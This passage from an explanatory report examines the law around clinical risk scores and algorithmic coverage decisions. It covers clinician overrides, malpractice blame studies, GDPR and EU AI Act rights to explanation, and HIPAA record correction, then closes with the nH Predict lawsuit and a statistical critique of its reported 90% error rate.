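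*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes that hospitals formally protect clinicians from liability when they override a flawed recommendation. But a nurse often can't know whether an alert is false until the blood results come back, and if it was false, she rarely needs protection. To influence her decision, the hospital would have to protect any override that was reasonable given what she knew at the time, including those that turn out badly.

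### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving clinicians a right to override a score. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

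The right belongs to the person the hospital appoints. A rule like the one in Sacramento might comply if the doctor was the overseer and could be reached in time, but the nurse at the bedside would be no better off. Awareness is also a modest goal, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had all learned to evaluate AI critically and planted errors still misled some of them.

A medical device that is an AI system, or relies on one for safety, is high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess it before sale. EU rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed that these requirements should not apply directly to medical devices. If that proposal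 succeeds, Article 14 may apply to medical devices only through later rules under device law.

Simple scores may fall outside the EU AI Act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Bamboo Health's staff chose the weights in its Narx Scores, so this exclusion would apply to them if the company sold them in Europe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some uses of logistic regression. A clinician could therefore have a stronger legal claim to override a neural network than a weighted average, although a patient can lose pain treatment because of either.

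### Malpractice

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the clinician's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. Following a score is not a complete defence, and rejecting one is not negligence in itself. For a score that flags a treatable condition such as sepsis, the clinician's exposure looks roughly like this:

| | The patient had the condition (score right) | The patient did not (score wrong) |
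|---|---|---|
| Score followed | Low, unless the treatment was careless | Moderate, if needless treatment did harm and a competent colleague would have seen the error |
| Score rejected | High, because the patient went untreated and the record contains a warning | Low, because the patient avoided needless treatment |

Courts have decided few cases that would test this. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched American decisions for a 2024 article and found only 51 in which software was involved in a physical injury, most of them not about AI. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued from general principles that the safest course for a doctor is to use AI to confirm standard care, because departing from the standard creates liability whether or not the AI recommended it. On that view, a doctor who ignores a score is safe from liability while most doctors ignore it, but the decision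 becomes harder to defend once most doctors follow the score or a hospital's policy requires it.

#### How lay people judge each case

In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how 2,000 American adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected advice from an AI system. Each participant read a scenario in which the system gave a doctor standard or unusual treatment advice, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient came to harm. When the advice was standard, participants judged doctors who accepted it more favourably than those who rejected it. When it was unusual, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care had no similar advantage. Participants therefore seemed to value both standard care and agreement with the AI, which conflict when the advice is unusual. But a doctor who rejected standard advice also gave unusual treatment, so the experiment can't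 show how much of the blame was for disagreeing with the software.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues separated the two in 2025 by keeping the doctor's mistake the same. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. These are the approximate shares who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case:

| What participants were told | Sided with the patient |
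|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist rejected its finding | 73% |
| The same, plus how often the AI's findings are false | 49% |

Rejecting a correct warning made the radiologist look much worse. Following a wrong all-clear offered little protection, and the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance. Neither experiment covers a doctor who follows a false alarm and harms the patient with needless treatment, the case closest to that of a patient who loses opioids because of a score. Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and judged them alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

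The last row of the table matters most for risk scores. Information about false findings removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the lung cancer case. A doctor who overrode Epic's opioid flag could tell a jury how often such flags are false, because Hooker and colleagues published the figure. For a score that nobody outside the company has tested, the source attributes might have been a doctor's only evidence.

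#### Judgment or compliance

The rules favour independent judgment. Software is exempt from FDA regulation only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, and the professional standard leaves clinicians free to reject them. But doctors still have an incentive to follow a warning. Suppose Epic's software flags all 14 patients to whom a doctor would normally prescribe opioids. About one will overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder within a year. If she prescribes to all 14, she may have to defend that outcome with an ignored warning in the chart. If she refuses them all, about 13 people go without pain relief even though they would not have had the predicted event.

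Those 13 could complain or sue, but they would have to prove that the refusal was substandard and injured them, and untreated pain leaves less evidence than an overdose. Even so, in 2001 a California jury awarded $1.5 million to the family of William Bergman, whose doctor had undertreated his pain when he was dying of lung cancer. The family had to sue under an elder abuse law because California did not allow a malpractice claim for pain once the patient had died.

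## Patients' rights to explanation, human review and appeal

Bergman's family won its case only after he had died. A patient who still needs treatment has to find out quickly why a doctor or insurer refused it, and have someone review the decision. In the European Union, she may have a right to both the explanation and the review, although the two leading court rulings are about credit.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

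Ruth, the invented patient with back pain, attends a clinic that refuses opioids to anyone whose estimated overdose risk is above 5%. If the clinic were in Germany, her best argument would come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

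A company that sells scores can argue that it only supplies a number and that someone else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument to a woman known as OQ after a lender refused her a loan. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, as banks did with SCHUFA's scores. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led them to refuse a loan almost every time.

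The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains.

#### From loans to medicine

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the ruling applies even if bank staff were involved, because they followed the score in almost every case. Ruth's clinic fits this description well, because its rule turns every score above 5% into a refusal and a doctor who reads out the result adds little. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities also treat effects on access to health services as significant. If an outside vendor calculates the score, Ruth may have rights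 against the vendor as well as the clinic.

Many other medical scores don't fit. If staff leave most sepsis alerts unacknowledged, it is hard to argue that the alerts determine what staff do. A doctor who treats an opioid score as one piece of evidence, and often prescribes despite a high score, is making her own decision. Article 22 is therefore most useful to patients whose clinicians nearly always defer to a score. It may not help a patient whose doctor usually makes independent decisions but deferred to the score in that patient's case. Ruth would also have to show how often her clinic follows the score, but the clinic holds those records.

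A court might hesitate to apply Article 22 to medicine because hospitals could then need explicit consent from patients too ill to give it. The article bars automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them in the substantial public interest. Hospitals normally use health data on the separate ground that they need it to provide care. If a score decided who got an urgent scan, a hospital not covered by such a law would need each patient's explicit consent. A judge could avoid this result by finding that a clinician made the decision, and most hospitals could name a clinician as the decision-maker.

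### What the clinic would have to explain

If Article 22 does apply, Ruth can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

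An expert for an Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

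That would help Ruth, because the clinic could tell her that removing the other woman's overdose from her record wouldn't bring her below the threshold. But the ruling doesn't require the clinic to show how accurate the score is for people with injuries like hers, or to justify the 5%.

The clinic or vendor could still claim that some of the information is a trade secret. It would then have to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much Ruth could see. National law can't settle the matter in advance by generally favouring trade secrets, as Austria's did. Under this procedure, a court could have an expert check a score like NarxCare's without publishing the coefficients.

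The process can be very slow. An Austrian court decided in CK's favour in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing it thought the company had already told her enough. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court's decision.

Even if a doctor made the decision, the GDPR lets Ruth see the data the clinic holds about her and have errors corrected. The EU guidelines apply the right of correction to scores as well as inputs, but she would find it much harder to prove a prediction wrong than an entry in her record.

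### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help patients whose doctors make the final decision, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even if they aren't fully automated. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the text as amended by July 2026.

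But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices are high-risk under a different provision, so a score's status as a regulated device doesn't give patients this right. Annex III does include some medical uses:

- sorting patients by urgency in emergency care, and assessing emergency calls
- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for health care services
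- assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance

A patient could ask for an explanation under Article 86 if software put her at the back of the queue in an emergency department. A patient with a sepsis score on an ordinary ward could not, and neither could Ruth, unless a public authority used her score to decide whether she was eligible for care.

Article 86 is also weaker than Article 22, because it offers an explanation but no human review or appeal. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that it applies only when the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. It is unclear whether patients can rely on Article 86 before then.

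### Correcting an American record

The United States has no general law like Article 22. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, lets patients see the records that a health provider or insurer uses to make decisions about them, and request amendments. The provider must normally respond within 60 days, but can refuse if the record is accurate and complete or if someone else created it. A patient's rights over an opioid score therefore depend partly on who created the record that contains the error.

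| What the patient disputes | Who is responsible | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| A prescription that a pharmacy recorded wrongly | The pharmacy | Request an amendment under HIPAA |
| The same entry in the state's PDMP | The state | Use any rights in state law; many states refer patients back to the pharmacy |
| A score saved in her chart | The clinic or hospital | See it and request an amendment |
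| A score that the PDMP software displays | The state and its vendor | Ask the state; she has no clear federal right |
| The formula or the threshold | The vendor, clinic or hospital | Complain; HIPAA gives her no right to change either |

HIPAA covers pharmacies but generally not the state agencies that run PDMPs, because those agencies don't treat or insure patients. The pharmacy is therefore usually the best place to start when seeking a correction. If it amends its record, it must make reasonable efforts to tell others who may rely on the old version, and a corrected report to the PDMP should change the score. Kathryn, whose scores rose because of her pets' drugs, would have had no HIPAA rights against a vet.

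A score in a hospital chart is harder to amend. The hospital could refuse on the grounds that NarxCare created the score and that the chart accurately shows what NarxCare displayed. The patient can then write a statement of disagreement, and the hospital must include the statement, or a summary of it, whenever it shares the disputed record. But a doctor who looks up the score directly through the PDMP would not see the statement.

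Discrimination law may help some patients more than privacy law does. In 2022 the Justice Department said that a doctor's office breaks the Americans with Disabilities Act if it turns people away because they take prescribed medication for opioid addiction. A history of taking that medication has the largest weight in NarxCare's revised overdose score. If a clinic turned a patient away because of her score, she could argue that it had indirectly rejected her for taking the medication, though she would have to show how much the medication contributed to the score.

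#### What the states add

Texas has gone further than most states on disclosure. Since January 2026, providers there have had to tell patients about AI used in their care in general, not only in diagnosis, normally no later than the day of treatment. A patient then knows to ask about a score, but she isn't entitled to an explanation or a new decision. California requires a disclaimer on messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, but that wouldn't cover a risk score. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with rights to reasons, correction and an appeal to a human, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

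State rules on human review, like California's, mostly concern insurers. Arizona forbids the reviewing doctor to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, and Texas bars automated systems from making denials, even in part. Maryland and Nebraska also set limits. None of these laws helps a patient whose own doctor refuses a prescription because of a score. They also generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans.

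### nH Predict and the end of Gene Lokken's coverage

Medicare Advantage patients have a federal right of appeal, and a dispute over a program called nH Predict shows how much that right can achieve. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. It predicts length of stay rather than risk, but an insurer can use the estimate as a cut-off, just as it can use a risk score.

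Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before ending his coverage, allegedly because of the program nH Predict. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the program, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, although the target may have applied to an average across many patients.

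UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It has publicly described the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said that doctors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), it admits that it didn't cover Lokken's care after the denial and that someone appealed on his behalf, but denies most of the other allegations.

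Both sides could be partly right. A doctor may have signed every denial, but if managers penalised staff for departing from the estimate, the estimate could still have determined the outcome of most cases. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a European court would ask how strongly staff relied on the estimate.

#### The rule and the appeal

In January 2024, too late to help Lokken, Medicare began requiring these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including their medical history and their doctor's recommendations. In guidance that February, it said that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage because of the prediction alone. The insurer has to reassess the patient, and a doctor or other suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds.

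Before an insurer stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility, it must give the patient at least two days' notice. The patient can appeal to a human reviewer outside the company by noon on the day before coverage ends, and the insurer must then explain in detail why it thinks the care is no longer necessary. The reviewer normally decides within about a day of receiving the information. A patient whose doctor refuses opioids because of a NarxCare score has no specific decision to challenge and gets no such explanation or outside review.

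Appealing is still hard for someone who is old and recovering from a fracture. They have a day or so to appeal, and if they stay in the facility and lose, they must pay for the extra days.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The court dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the same subject, as AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* discusses. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The case therefore depends on whether they did, and the patients could win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate.

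This also limits what they can find out. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also hand over records from its AI review board and records about the pay, performance and discipline of staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

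The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the patients' account, but the company may have changed other parts of its review process at the same time.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. Georgetown Law's list of major filings up to 18 September 2026 includes no trial and no ruling on whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for that ruling, with the case expected to be ready for trial about a year later. Those dates may have been postponed, because in September a judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and told both sides to propose changes to the timetable, according to the *Scheduling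 Order* (2026).

The new defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients argue that they overpaid for insurance that promised review by medical staff. If the defence succeeds, they could lose that claim for damages, but *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that they also seek compensation for the broken promises themselves.

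Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches. Even if the patients win, many will not benefit personally. Estates or executors now represent five of the eight patients in the Lokken case. *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) records that one of the five, William Hull, died after joining the lawsuit.

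### Why 90% is not the error rate

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would review the other 99,800. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

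The true figure depends on who appeals. If patients with wrongful denials were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, the 200 would resemble a random sample and 90% would be a fair estimate. But people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, especially if their doctor supports them. Each row of this table would produce the same 200 appeals and 180 reversals:

| Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed | Rightly denied patients who appealed | Difference in appeal rates |
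|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20% | 0.20% | None |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 times |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 81 times |

Some patients with very strong cases are too ill to appeal or have no relative to help them, which would make the difference smaller. A reversal also doesn't prove that the program predicted badly. The reviewer may have seen new medical records, or the prediction may have been accurate for similar patients on average but too short for this one.

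Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same problem. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Reviewers therefore overturned about one in ten of all denials, and the appeal results don't show how many of the rest were wrong.

A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported on a sample of such denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That isn't nH Predict's error rate either, because the sample covered many kinds of care and UnitedHealth says it began using the program only in July 2019. To measure the program's effect, an auditor would need a random sample of the denials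 that followed its estimates, including those that patients never appealed.
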